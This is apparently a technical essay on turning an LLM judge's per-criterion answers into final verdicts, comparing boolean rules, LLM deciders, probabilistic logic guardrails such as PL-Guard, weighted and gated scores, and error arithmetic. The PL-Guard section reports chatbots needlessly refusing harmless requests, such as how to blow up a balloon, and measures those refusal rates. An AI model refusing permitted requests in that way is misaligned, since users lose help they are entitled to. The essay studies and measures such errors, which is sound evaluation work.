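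These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more flexible. They also had to act under a policy, which is a different task from reviewing a list of sub-judgements. And a majority of participants can be wrong about what a company should do. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a model will use common sense merely because it has read the case. If the shop shows a decider its rule and a "fail" on C3, the decider may well block the harmless draft as the rule does, and the shop will have paid for an extra call. The shop would have to tell the decider when to make exceptions, or train it on examples, and then check that it still blocks drafts with wrong deadlines.

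### Separate assessments first, overall judgement last

One way to use an overall judgement without letting it dominate a decision is to delay it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes this for executives making choices such as whether to acquire a company. Its method, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, draws on research on job interviews, where interviewers do better if they rate candidates on separate qualities chosen beforehand than if they simply have a conversation.

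The executives first agree on a list of assessments that bear on the decision, and give each to a different analyst. The analysts start from base rates where they can, such as how often similar acquisitions have paid off. They rate the option relative to others and state how confident they are. The executives then discuss the assessments one at a time. They make an overall judgement only after that, and may then use their intuition. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition". *Noise* (2021), which Kahneman and Sibony wrote with Cass Sunstein, recommends the protocol for any evaluation that involves weighing several dimensions, with the main aim of reducing unwanted variation in judgements.

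Kahneman had tried something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He had interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one after another, and then close their eyes and give an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted the recruits' later performance much better than the army's old interviews had. The overall score did about as well as the sum. This is encouraging for letting a judge give the final verdict, but it gives no reason to prefer a judge to a formula.

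The shop could copy the protocol by making a separate call for each criterion and then giving a decider the answers, the reasons and the draft. Separate calls would rule out the halo effect only if each call received just the part of the draft it needs. Executives also have knowledge that their analysts lack, while a decider is often the same model that made the sub-judgements. If the decider receives no new information, the final step can add little except another chance for the verdict to change.

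### Which exceptions to write down

Legal scholars have long had a version of this dispute, over rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work each time somebody has to interpret them. Detail is worth writing in advance when the same situation will come up often.

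Suppose the shop needs two hours to write and test an exception for order numbers, and an employee needs one minute to sort out each draft that the rule wrongly blocks. The exception starts saving time after 120 such drafts. A busy shop will reach that number quickly, so order numbers belong in the rule. It may see one burned hand in ten years, and an exception for that would never save as much time as it took to write. An LLM decider can judge individual cases with very little effort, so it makes sense to leave more situations to judgement than the shop could when only employees could judge them. The comparison also has to include the harm caused by the LLM's mistakes.

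Kaplow treats timing and the amount of detail in a law as separate questions, a point he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be as detailed as its writer likes, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so rules need not have the crudeness people often object to, catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct. Comparing the shop's four-criterion formula with a decider that considers everything in the draft sets a simple rule against a complex standard. A fairer comparison would use a rule with the twenty most common exceptions written in. Nobody could foresee every exception to that rule either, but the unforeseen ones would affect far fewer drafts.

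In Kaplow's analysis, people are also more likely to comply with rules because they can find out what the rules require before acting. The same holds for the model that writes the shop's drafts, since the shop can put its rule in that model's instructions. With an LLM decider, the shop learns what the decider objects to only after the drafts come back.

OpenAI makes a related argument for judgement in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that as models become more capable and their actions more consequential, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. This is Kaplow's case for standards, applied to how a model should behave rather than how it should grade. An assistant has to do something in an unforeseen situation, while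 a grader can send the case to a person.

### A model in place of a vote

*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* describes the 2026 contest entry in which a University of Aveiro team replaced majority voting with a model. The team's original rule depended on the type of question. For yes-or-no questions, the most common answer won, with ties going to "yes". For list questions, an item needed the support of about half the models.

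The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each candidate answer for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the retrieved documents, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 merge the best answers. The team used models for this because they can check answers against the evidence and combine useful parts of different answers. Both reasons depend on the judge seeing the evidence as well as the answers, so this was a full-case decider.

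The team reports that the judge outperformed majority voting, but the published scores don't include a clean comparison, because the two methods mostly ran on different batches of questions. The closest match is in the second batch, in the part of the contest where the organisers supplied the documents. There the judge-based system faced an ensemble of two models:

| Type of question | Judge-based system | Two-model ensemble |
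|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (F1) | 0.893 | 0.852 |
| List (F1) | 0.437 | 0.406 |
| Single fact (higher if the right answer ranks nearer the top) | 0.300 | 0.350 |

The systems differed in more than how they combined answers. In the part where teams had to find their own documents, the judge's paragraph-length answers ranked third and fourth for recall, the share of the reference text's wording that they reproduced, but only 49th and 51st for F1, which also penalises padding. The organisers' human evaluation was still to come. In later batches the team relied mainly on groups of models that debate each other, which it found easier to debug.

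Majority voting is also a weak baseline. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out that a vote fails whenever the correct answer is in the minority, and trains a model to combine candidate solutions instead. But the fixed methods tested in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also consistently outperformed majority voting, without using a model to decide. One of them adapts the "surprisingly popular" rule, which favours an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. All three papers combine several answers to the same question, so they are only indirect evidence about how to combine answers on different criteria.

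### Direct tests

Very few studies give an LLM and a rule the same fixed set of sub-judgements and compare their verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a training study that favours implicit aggregation, compares a weighted sum with a single-pass judge, so it doesn't test this directly. The closest to a direct test is the trial-matching study by Jin and colleagues, in which GPT-4's scores were better than simple percentages at excluding unsuitable trials.

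The model also did better at ranking suitable trials. On a measure of how well the top ten trials are chosen and ordered, where 1 is perfect, its eligibility score reached 0.73, against 0.61 for the best percentage. Jin and colleagues also tried adding the model's scores to the percentage of inclusion criteria met, then subtracting one point if the patient failed any inclusion criterion and another if any exclusion criterion applied. This combination barely improved on the model's eligibility score alone, raising the result from 0.725 to 0.728 for ranking and from 0.790 to 0.798 for exclusion.

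Those two deductions are the closest the study comes to a boolean rule, and the paper doesn't report how they perform without the model's scores. The researchers deliberately kept the formulas simple to show what the language model could do. They also didn't vary the model's input, so we can't tell from the results whether it weighed the labels better or corrected some of them. The patients were synthetic, and the model was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The obvious comparison, a plain AND over the same labels, would have taken almost no compute.

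## The case for weights, probabilities and mixed designs

A combiner can be an explicit formula without being a plain boolean rule. The formula can use the model's uncertainty about each answer, or part of it can be fitted to labelled examples. Rule-Based Rewards did both by multiplying the grader's probabilities and fitting a weight to each term. People who favour such designs accept much of the case for fixed rules, but they object to the cut-off that turns 0.51 into a "yes" and 0.49 into a "no", because it treats a near-tie as a certainty.

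### The shop's rule with probabilities

Suppose the model gives each of the shop's criteria a probability. If we treat the criteria as independent, an AND becomes a product, and X OR Y becomes 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y). The probability that a draft satisfies the shop's rule is then

C1 × C3 × [1 − (1 − C2)(1 − C4)]

For the harmless draft that repeats the customer's order number, the model might give 0.95 for the deadline, 0.9 each for citation and tone, and 0.45 for privacy, because an order number might count as personal data. The formula then gives 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.42. The draft with the wrong deadline might get 0.05 for the deadline and 0.95 for privacy, which gives about 0.05. A boolean rule with a cut-off of 0.5 on each criterion blocks both drafts. With the probabilities, the shop could block anything under 0.3, send anything over 0.7 and have an employee check the rest. The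 employee could then approve the first draft, while the second would still be blocked.

This works only if the model gives an uncertain answer about the order number. If it gives C3 a probability of 0.02, the harmless draft scores 0.02 and no employee sees it.

### PL-Guard

Researchers have used this kind of logic to build guardrails, programs that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. An early one, *R^2-Guard* (2024), combined probabilities for categories such as self-harm with weighted logical rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities.

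1. Before the chatbot goes into use, someone writes the policy as predicates (yes-or-no facts about a request or a reply) and rules that join them. A language model can do this, but for the experiments the researchers wrote the policies with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand.
2. The chatbot drafts a reply to a request.
3. For each predicate, a model reads the request and the draft and has to answer "True" or "False". The system takes the probabilities of those two words, q(True) and q(False), and computes q(True) / (q(True) + q(False)).
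4. ProbLog works out the probability of each rule. In the main policy every rule is an AND of one fact about the request and one about the reply. For example, a reply is unsafe if the request concerns cyber abuse AND the reply gives steps to follow. Eight rules define unsafe help, and five define needless refusal.
5. If the most probable unsafe-help rule is above 0.5, the system recommends refusing or rewriting. If no unsafe-help rule is, but a needless-refusal rule is, it recommends answering. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft. The chatbot then writes its final reply with the recommendation in its prompt.

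In one case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The model gave 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, so the system recommended answering.

Multiplying probabilities is stricter than applying a cut-off to each predicate. With a threshold of 0.5, two predicates at 0.7 would both count as true under a boolean rule, but their product is 0.49, just under the threshold. If all conditions were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 0.79 in a rule with three conditions and about 0.84 in a rule with four.

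The researchers tested the system on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. The chatbot was Phi-3, a fairly old model with 14 billion parameters, and a different model graded the final replies.

| Method | Unsafe requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
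| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one unsafe reply and the judge let through twelve, but PL-Guard mishandled 36 harmless requests and the judge 13. PL-Guard therefore prevented eleven more unsafe replies than the judge but made 23 more needless refusals. Chatterji and colleagues consider unsafe help the more serious error, which is reasonable for many products.

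The comparison doesn't show that the logic made better decisions, though. The judge applied the whole policy from its prompt in a single pass, so splitting the decision may account for part of the difference. PL-Guard may also be stricter. A judge with stricter instructions, or PL-Guard with a higher threshold, might have produced a different trade-off. The published results use only the 0.5 threshold.

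Chatterji and colleagues also tested versions of the policy with 4, 8, 16 and 24 predicates. Unsafe help fell from 2.0% with 4 predicates to 1.5% with 8 and 0.5% with 16 or 24. Needless refusals fell from 16.4% to 16.0%, then to 14.4% with 16 or 24. These differences are small, since 2.0% of 200 replies is only four. The shortest policy, which had one rule for each kind of error, produced most of the improvement over having no guardrail.

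PL-Guard can fail because the model misjudges a predicate, the policy has a gap, the threshold is badly set, or the chatbot ignores the recommendation. The researchers trace one failure in detail, and it involves the first two. When a user asked how to get another person's official record, the model assigned a probability of only 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the reply gives harmful instructions". ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get 0.006, and the reply went out. The researchers concede that the reply was arguably safe, since it pointed the user to the relevant government office. They suggest adding predicates for third-party records and for whether the user has authorisation.

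### Many weak rules

Since a reply is unsafe if it breaks any rule, the natural way to combine the rules is OR. PL-Guard uses the strongest rule instead because small probabilities accumulate under OR. Suppose a policy has sixteen independent rules and each gets a probability of 0.05. The probability that the reply breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system would block a reply that almost certainly complies with each individual rule. With four such rules, the figure would be 0.19. A policy writer who split four rules into sixteen to make them more precise could therefore block nearly everything. PL-Guard's main policy has eight unsafe-help rules, so if they were independent, a probability of about 0.083 on each would reach 0.5.

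The arithmetic is correct. If a reply really had sixteen independent 5% chances of breaking the policy, it would be more likely than not to break it, and blocking it would be sensible. But 0.05 may be just the background level a model gives any predicate that plainly doesn't apply. The rules also overlap, since several share a predicate such as "the reply gives steps", and treating overlapping risks as independent usually overstates the total.

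Using only the highest rule probability avoids this but can err the other way. If a reply has a 0.4 probability of breaking each of three independent rules, it has a 0.78 probability of breaking at least one, yet PL-Guard would let it through. Which error is worse depends on whether rules given a probability of 0.4 are in fact broken about 40% of the time.

### How far to trust the probabilities

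A set of probabilities is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given 0.7 turn out to be true. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not calibrated, and there is evidence that probabilities taken from a model's choice of words can be far from calibrated.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of getting a probability from a judge choosing between two answers: reading the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, and asking the model to write down a probability. Over 490 pairs, the average error was 0.27 for the next-word probabilities and 0.12 for the written ones. When the next-word probabilities strongly favoured the first answer, at 0.98 on average, that answer had won only 61% of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking one criterion, but PL-Guard takes its probabilities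 from the model's next word in much the same way.

The choice of answer words can also matter. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) had models answer "A" or "B" and found that which letter stood for "true" had a large effect, so the researchers assigned the letters at random. A model generally biased towards the word "True" would raise all of PL-Guard's probabilities.

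Another problem is that the probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that they are effectively yes-or-no answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of answers for which 23 of a judge's 24 probabilities were nearly 0 or 1. With a judge like that, the shop's plan to have an employee review drafts scored between 0.3 and 0.7 would catch very few drafts.

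Keeping the probabilities still helped to rank answers in their experiments, but it helped less with a better judge. With Mistral-7B, a small model, adding up probabilities put 93.5% of pairs in the right order, against 74.1% for adding up yes-or-no answers. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 96.9% and 91.0%. Part of the gap comes from the many ties that yes-or-no answers produce. When the task was only to pick the best answer in a group, Qwen was right 96.6% of the time with probabilities and 95.0% with yes-or-no answers. A team that has to accept or reject drafts one at a time doesn't rank them, so it might gain even less.

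Developers can correct the probabilities with human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model judges, compared the share of work that passed a cut-off of 7 with the share that people accepted. With raw scores, the typical gap was 24 percentage points and the largest was 58. Fitting the judge's scores directly to people's accept-or-reject decisions brought the typical gap to zero. Ignoring the judge and using the average acceptance rate from the labels did the same, so a correct overall rate is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

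### Weights that depend on other criteria

Weights let a designer make some criteria count more than others, but in a weighted sum, high scores on other criteria can still make up for a low score on a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. One remedy is a gate, such as an earlier benchmark's rule, described in *PPT-Eval* (2026), that sets the score to zero if any critical item fails and otherwise averages the rest. *PPT-Eval*, which tests AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, found this rule too harsh. The rule gave zero to an agent that had added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place, so *PPT-Eval* changed the formula to keep partial credit.

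Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with a more specific fault. Some criteria only deserve credit if another one holds. The shop's C2, for example, asks for the policy behind the deadline, and a citation is worth little when the deadline itself is wrong. A plain weighted sum counts it anyway. Their method, GEAR, starts from that sum:

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

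Here p is the probability that a criterion holds and w is its weight, which is negative for faults. Before adding up, GEAR lowers the probability of any criterion whose prerequisite is in doubt:

adjusted probability = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

In this formula, q is the adjusted probability of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where one criterion decides whether another applies. A criterion with two prerequisites has a bracket for each.

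In one GEAR example, a patient's potassium level is 3.9. The first criterion is that the answer says this is normal, and the second is that it concludes low potassium is probably not the cause of the symptoms. The first is a strong prerequisite for the second. Suppose the criteria have equal weights and an answer gets probabilities of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. The plain sum gives it 0.50. GEAR lowers the second probability to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25, and the score falls to 0.18. A hard gate would remove all credit for the second criterion and leave 0.05. If the first criterion had scored 0.9, GEAR would have lowered the second only to 0.83.

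The researchers trained two chatbots on medical, writing and legal tasks, using each scoring method in turn as the reward. These are the average results, as graded by a separate model:

| Chatbot | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate. The researchers attribute this to the judge's mistakes, because a gate turns one mistaken "no" into the loss of everything that depends on it. This counts against strict rules, at least for training with a small judge. It applies less to a final accept-or-reject decision, where the shop doesn't want to give partial credit for a wrong date.

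GEAR also removed most undeserved credit, cutting a measure of credit that survives a failed prerequisite from 0.0922 under the weighted sum to 0.0032. It removed some deserved credit too. In 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65% of the credit where the prerequisite held, while the hard gate kept 23%.

Lv and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, rewriting each criterion to include its prerequisite and then using the ordinary weighted sum. This achieved about half of GEAR's improvement, raising the average over both chatbots from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The shop could do this by changing C2 to "the reply gives the correct deadline and cites the policy behind it".

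GEAR also needs a map of which criteria depend on which. The researchers had a language model draw one for every rubric, and two people who checked 180 of the links found 91.7% of them valid. They didn't check how many links were missing. A chatbot trained with random links did slightly worse than one trained with no links. The method covers only prerequisites, so it can't express alternatives, such as the shop's rule that a draft needs a citation or a polite tone.

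### The pattern of answers as evidence

An exam gives another way to think about a list of criteria. Two students can each get two questions out of three right, but an examiner who knows which questions are hard may draw different conclusions about them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the statistics of exams to rubrics and call the result Rubric Response Theory. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

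P = Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when quality equals difficulty. The method looks for the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures. To do so it multiplies P for every criterion the answer met, 1 − P for every one it failed, and a bell curve centred on zero that makes extreme qualities less likely. The z with the highest product becomes the score. A small neural network estimates a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers keep updating it as training goes on.

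One example has three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that fails only the hard criterion gets a quality of about 0.34, while one that fails only the easy criterion gets about 0.25. A count gives both two out of three. The second answer scores lower because a good answer would very rarely fail the easy criterion. With a logistic curve instead, which is also common in exam statistics, the ranking would depend only on a weighted sum of the passes, with the discriminations as weights.

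Training Qwen3.5-4B on these scores raised the share of criteria it met by 1.7 percentage points more than training on ordinary point totals did. On two other models the methods were about level, with these scores doing 0.2 points worse on one and 0.1 points better on the other. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so a 1.7-point advantage on one of three models is modest evidence.

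The saving in judging time is more convincing. The method estimates how informative each criterion would be, so it can select which ones to check. A version that checked half the criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them and roughly halved the judging time.

The score is hard to use for a policy because it weights each criterion by how much it reveals about a draft's quality, not by how much the criterion matters. If nearly every draft at the shop protects personal data, including the bad ones, C3 will reveal little about quality, and a leak could lower a draft's score less than a clumsy sentence. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality and that, once this quality is known, the answers on different criteria are independent. In the researchers' tests, quality explained between 73% and 85% of the dependence between criteria, and the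 rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording.

### Between the average and the worst answer

Some applications need a strict combiner and others a lenient one, and a single formula can cover the whole range. The power mean of n scores is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more and the result moves towards the worst one, and as p rises it moves towards the best. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the exponent as an "optimism parameter". For scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 the results are:

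| p | Power mean |
|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.700 (the worst score) |
| −10 | 0.773 |
| −1 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.867 (the average) |
| 10 | 0.925 |
| +∞ | 1.000 (the best score) |

*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) uses this to grade AI systems. To show why strictness should vary, Meshkov gives the example of a medical answer that makes three correct statements about heart attacks but also advises seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital at once. The average is 0.75, which would pass a typical cut-off of 0.7. In his method, a model rates each statement on a five-level scale (1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 or 0), and the user sets a "temperature" between 0.1 (strict) and 1.0 (lenient) that determines p. The method also applies a separate penalty for statements at the lowest level. Changing the temperature requires no new model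 calls.

The results give little support to the power mean. On two of three comparisons with human ratings, the method was about level with RAGAS, a common tool that averages yes-or-no answers. On the third it did better, with a rank correlation of 0.480 against 0.411. But when Meshkov replaced the power mean with a plain average, the correlations dropped by only 0.004, 0.000 and 0.008. Replacing the five levels with yes or no lowered one of them by 0.244, so the gain came mostly from asking for finer answers. Meshkov did not test any field like medicine, where he expects strict settings to be useful, and checking summaries for accuracy worked best at a lenient setting.

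The power mean adds something to boolean rules only when the answers come in degrees. With yes-or-no answers and any positive p, the result is f raised to the power 1/p, where f is the share of criteria that hold, so it ranks cases in the same order as a count of the criteria met. For zero or negative p, a single "no" makes the result zero, so only a draft that meets every criterion can pass, as under AND.

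### Rules and models side by side

Other designs keep a boolean rule and a language model separate and combine their verdicts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to join language models with rules, includes a design that takes the strictest verdict. A rule checks structured data such as payment details, a model reads the text, and if either flags a payment, it is held for a person to review. The catalogue recommends this design where a wrongly strict outcome is much less serious than a wrongly loose one, where the rule and the model check different information, and where the strict outcome isn't final. It advises against the design where strictness does harm, such as by withholding an emergency call. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, similarly passes an agent's process only if a rule and a judge both pass it.

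With this pattern, the shop could catch the cheerful reply about the burned hand, because a model that reads the draft could hold it even though it passed all four criteria. The pattern wouldn't help the draft with the order number, because a second judge can only add reasons to hold a draft.

Averaging the two verdicts lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but it also brings back compensation, where a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, scores some tasks as λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × model score. It uses only the rule where code can check everything and only the model where code can check nothing, and it gives the model more weight on tasks that depend more on a user's preferences. At λ = 0.5, an assistant that scored zero on the rule could still get half marks if the model gave it full marks.

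A third arrangement uses a language model only for hard cases. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a set of small programs votes on which of two answers is better, and a language model takes over when the programs abstain or their combined probability is close to 0.5. Most decisions therefore don't need the language model. This arrangement would also suit the shop's two drafts. The rule would block the draft with the wrong deadline, and a decider or an employee would check the one with the uncertain order number. As with the shop's own probabilities, the arrangement depends on the first stage abstaining or giving a probability near 0.5 in the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

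### What the extra flexibility costs

A criterion's influence depends on how the judge scores it as well as on its weight, so weights are harder to set by hand than they look. Suppose a judge gives an average of 0.95 to drafts with the right deadline and 0.05 to drafts with a wrong one, but 0.6 to polite drafts and 0.4 to rude ones. With equal weights, getting the deadline right adds 0.9 to the total and being polite adds 0.2, so the deadline counts four and a half times as much, a ratio the shop might be happy with but didn't choose.

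Fan and colleagues found that correcting for this made rankings worse, even when the correction used the true answers. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Limiting how much any one score could affect the total worked better and needed no labels. They also compared three sets of weights in ten settings. The benchmark's official weights, meant to reflect importance, ranked fewer groups correctly than equal weights in four settings and made no difference in two. Weights learned from labelled data did better than equal weights in nine settings, usually by a point or two, though the researchers warn that such weights can easily overfit the training examples.

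Learning a whole rule from data takes far more labelled examples than learning weights. The shop could have people label drafts and record how often they approve drafts with each of the sixteen combinations of answers. That table could represent any boolean rule, including exceptions that a weighted sum can't. But the number of combinations doubles with every criterion, and each needs its own examples. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studies the same problem for groups of judges. The error of a simple weighted combination of K judges shrinks roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of labels. For a full table with M possible patterns, the error is roughly M log M / n, and M grows exponentially with K.

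On real data, simple combinations had a lower error than full tables in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a clear margin. Tables had the lower error in an artificial test where the right answer depended on six judges jointly and there were enough labels to cover the patterns. Zhu and colleagues were combining several judges' opinions of the same thing, which tend to agree. The criteria in a policy like the shop's interact more, so simple combinations may do less well there. But the shop already knows how its criteria interact and can write that down without any labels.

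The flexible designs are also harder to read. Anyone at the shop can follow "C1 AND C3 AND (C2 OR C4)", and PL-Guard's rules are nearly as plain once the probabilities are in place. A medical rubric in GEAR averages eleven criteria and eleven links between them, and each link has a discount. In Rubric Response Theory, the difficulty of each criterion comes from a neural network that changes during training, so the same four answers can get a different score a week later. If a customer asked why the shop held back a reply, the shop could explain it clearly with the boolean rule but could say very little with Rubric Response Theory.

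## How errors in the parts reach the verdict

A boolean rule makes no mistakes of logic, but some of the answers it combines are wrong. How often they lead to a wrong verdict depends on the rule and can be estimated with simple arithmetic. The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, so that misreading one criterion makes a model no more likely to misread another. It also assumes that the model is right 95% of the time on each criterion, whether the true answer is yes or no. The largest grader in Mu and colleagues' tests and the nine-vote majority in *SLR-Eval* were about that accurate.

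### AND blocks too much

If a model reads each of n criteria correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a case that meets every criterion passes an AND with probability 0.95ⁿ, because the model must read all of them correctly. A case that violates exactly one criterion passes only if the model misreads that criterion and reads the others correctly, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

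| Criteria | Compliant cases that pass | Cases with one violation that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 77% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.9% |

These errors therefore mostly harm compliant cases. Each extra criterion gives the model another chance to fail a compliant case wrongly, but makes a non-compliant case only slightly less likely to pass. To pass 95% of compliant cases, a judge would need to be about 99.0% accurate on each of five criteria, or 99.5% on each of ten.

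One hard criterion can cause as many false failures as five moderately hard ones. If a judge is 99% accurate on four criteria and 80% accurate on the fifth, an AND again passes 77% of compliant cases. But the false-pass rate now depends heavily on which criterion is violated. It is 19% for the hard criterion and less than 1% for any other.

### Forgiving one failure

With five criteria, a rule that tolerates a single "no" passes 98% of compliant cases instead of 77%, but it also passes 82% of cases with one real violation. In most of the violating cases that pass, the model has judged every criterion correctly, and its four yeses are enough. The rule can't distinguish these from compliant cases with one misread criterion, because both produce four yeses and a no, as the shop's two problem drafts did.

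Suppose the shop had five criteria, all required, and that out of 1,000 drafts, 900 met all of them and 100 violated one.

| | AND | At least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts blocked | 204 | 20 |
| Bad drafts sent | 4 | 82 |

The looser rule makes 102 mistakes in total, about half the stricter rule's 208. But the shop should prefer it only if sending a bad draft does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one, which seems unlikely when bad drafts give wrong refund deadlines. A count is the right rule when the policy itself tolerates a miss, but otherwise it is a poor way to correct for a judge's mistakes.

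Asking about each criterion three times and taking the majority answer reduces both kinds of error. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. An AND over five majority answers then passes 96% of compliant drafts and only 0.7% of drafts with one violation. This triples the number of model calls, and the gain is smaller if the three answers tend to be wrong together.

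### OR lets too much through

OR reverses the pattern. A case that meets none of the criteria should fail, but one mistaken "yes" is enough to pass it. This happens 23% of the time with five criteria (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% of the time with ten. PL-Guard avoids OR because errors accumulate in this way. A case that meets exactly one of five criteria wrongly fails only 4% of the time, because the model has to misread that criterion and read the other four correctly. Requiring two yeses cuts the false passes to 2%, but then 82% of the cases that meet just one criterion fail.

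In trial screening, a model that checks ten exclusion criteria joined by OR would wrongly exclude 40% of patients who meet none of them. If the trial also has five inclusion criteria joined by AND, only 46% of eligible patients would pass all fifteen checks.

The shop's actual rule, C1 AND C3 AND (C2 OR C4), uses both operations. A draft that meets all four criteria passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²), or 90%. The last part rarely fails, because the model would have to misread both the citation and the tone. A draft with a proper citation and a rude tone passes 86% of the time. The draft with the wrong deadline, which meets the other three criteria, passes 4.7% of the time.

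These figures depend heavily on the judge being as good at spotting violations as it is at recognising compliance. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes how researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with those rates on each of five criteria would pass at least 82% of compliant cases, more than the symmetric judge, but it would also pass at least 64% of cases with one violation, where the symmetric judge passed 4%. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness, because most cases are usually valid. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a majority vote among the models helped only marginally, and the researchers proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output.

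### When a decider helps

An LLM decider that reviews the rule's verdicts can fix some wrong ones, but it can also spoil right ones. Let e be the rule's error rate, c the probability that the decider fixes a wrong verdict, and d the probability that it spoils a right one. The decider reduces errors if

c × e > d × (1 − e)

or, put another way, if c/d is greater than the rule's accuracy divided by its error rate. For an AND over criteria judged with 95% accuracy, this gives:

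| Cases | Rule's accuracy | c/d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant, 10 criteria | 60% | 1.5 |
| Compliant, 5 criteria | 77% | 3.4 |
| One violation, 5 criteria | 96% | 24 |
| One violation, 10 criteria | 97% | 31 |

A decider can thus improve on the rule fairly easily for compliant cases, especially with long lists of criteria, because the rule blocks so many of them by mistake. On cases with a real violation, the rule is nearly always right, so the decider can do little except add errors. If the decider fixed half of all wrong verdicts and spoiled 5% of right ones, then among the shop's 1,000 drafts it would cut the number of good drafts blocked from 204 to 137 and raise the number of bad drafts sent from 4 to 7, which most shops would probably accept.

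However, total errors are a misleading measure here. A decider that looked only at blocked drafts and tossed a coin to decide whether to send each one would release 102 good drafts and 48 bad ones. Total errors would fall from 208 to 154, so this useless decider would meet the condition above, but only because two thirds of the blocked drafts were good. Anyone testing a decider therefore has to measure c and d separately on compliant and violating cases, and decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

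*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any extra model call and shows that it quickly gets stricter as the first step gets more accurate. If the first step is right 75% of the time, c (the share of wrong answers the second step fixes) has to be at least three times d (the share of right answers it spoils). At 95%, c has to be at least nineteen times d, so a second step that spoils more than about 5% of right answers can't help, even if it fixes every wrong one.

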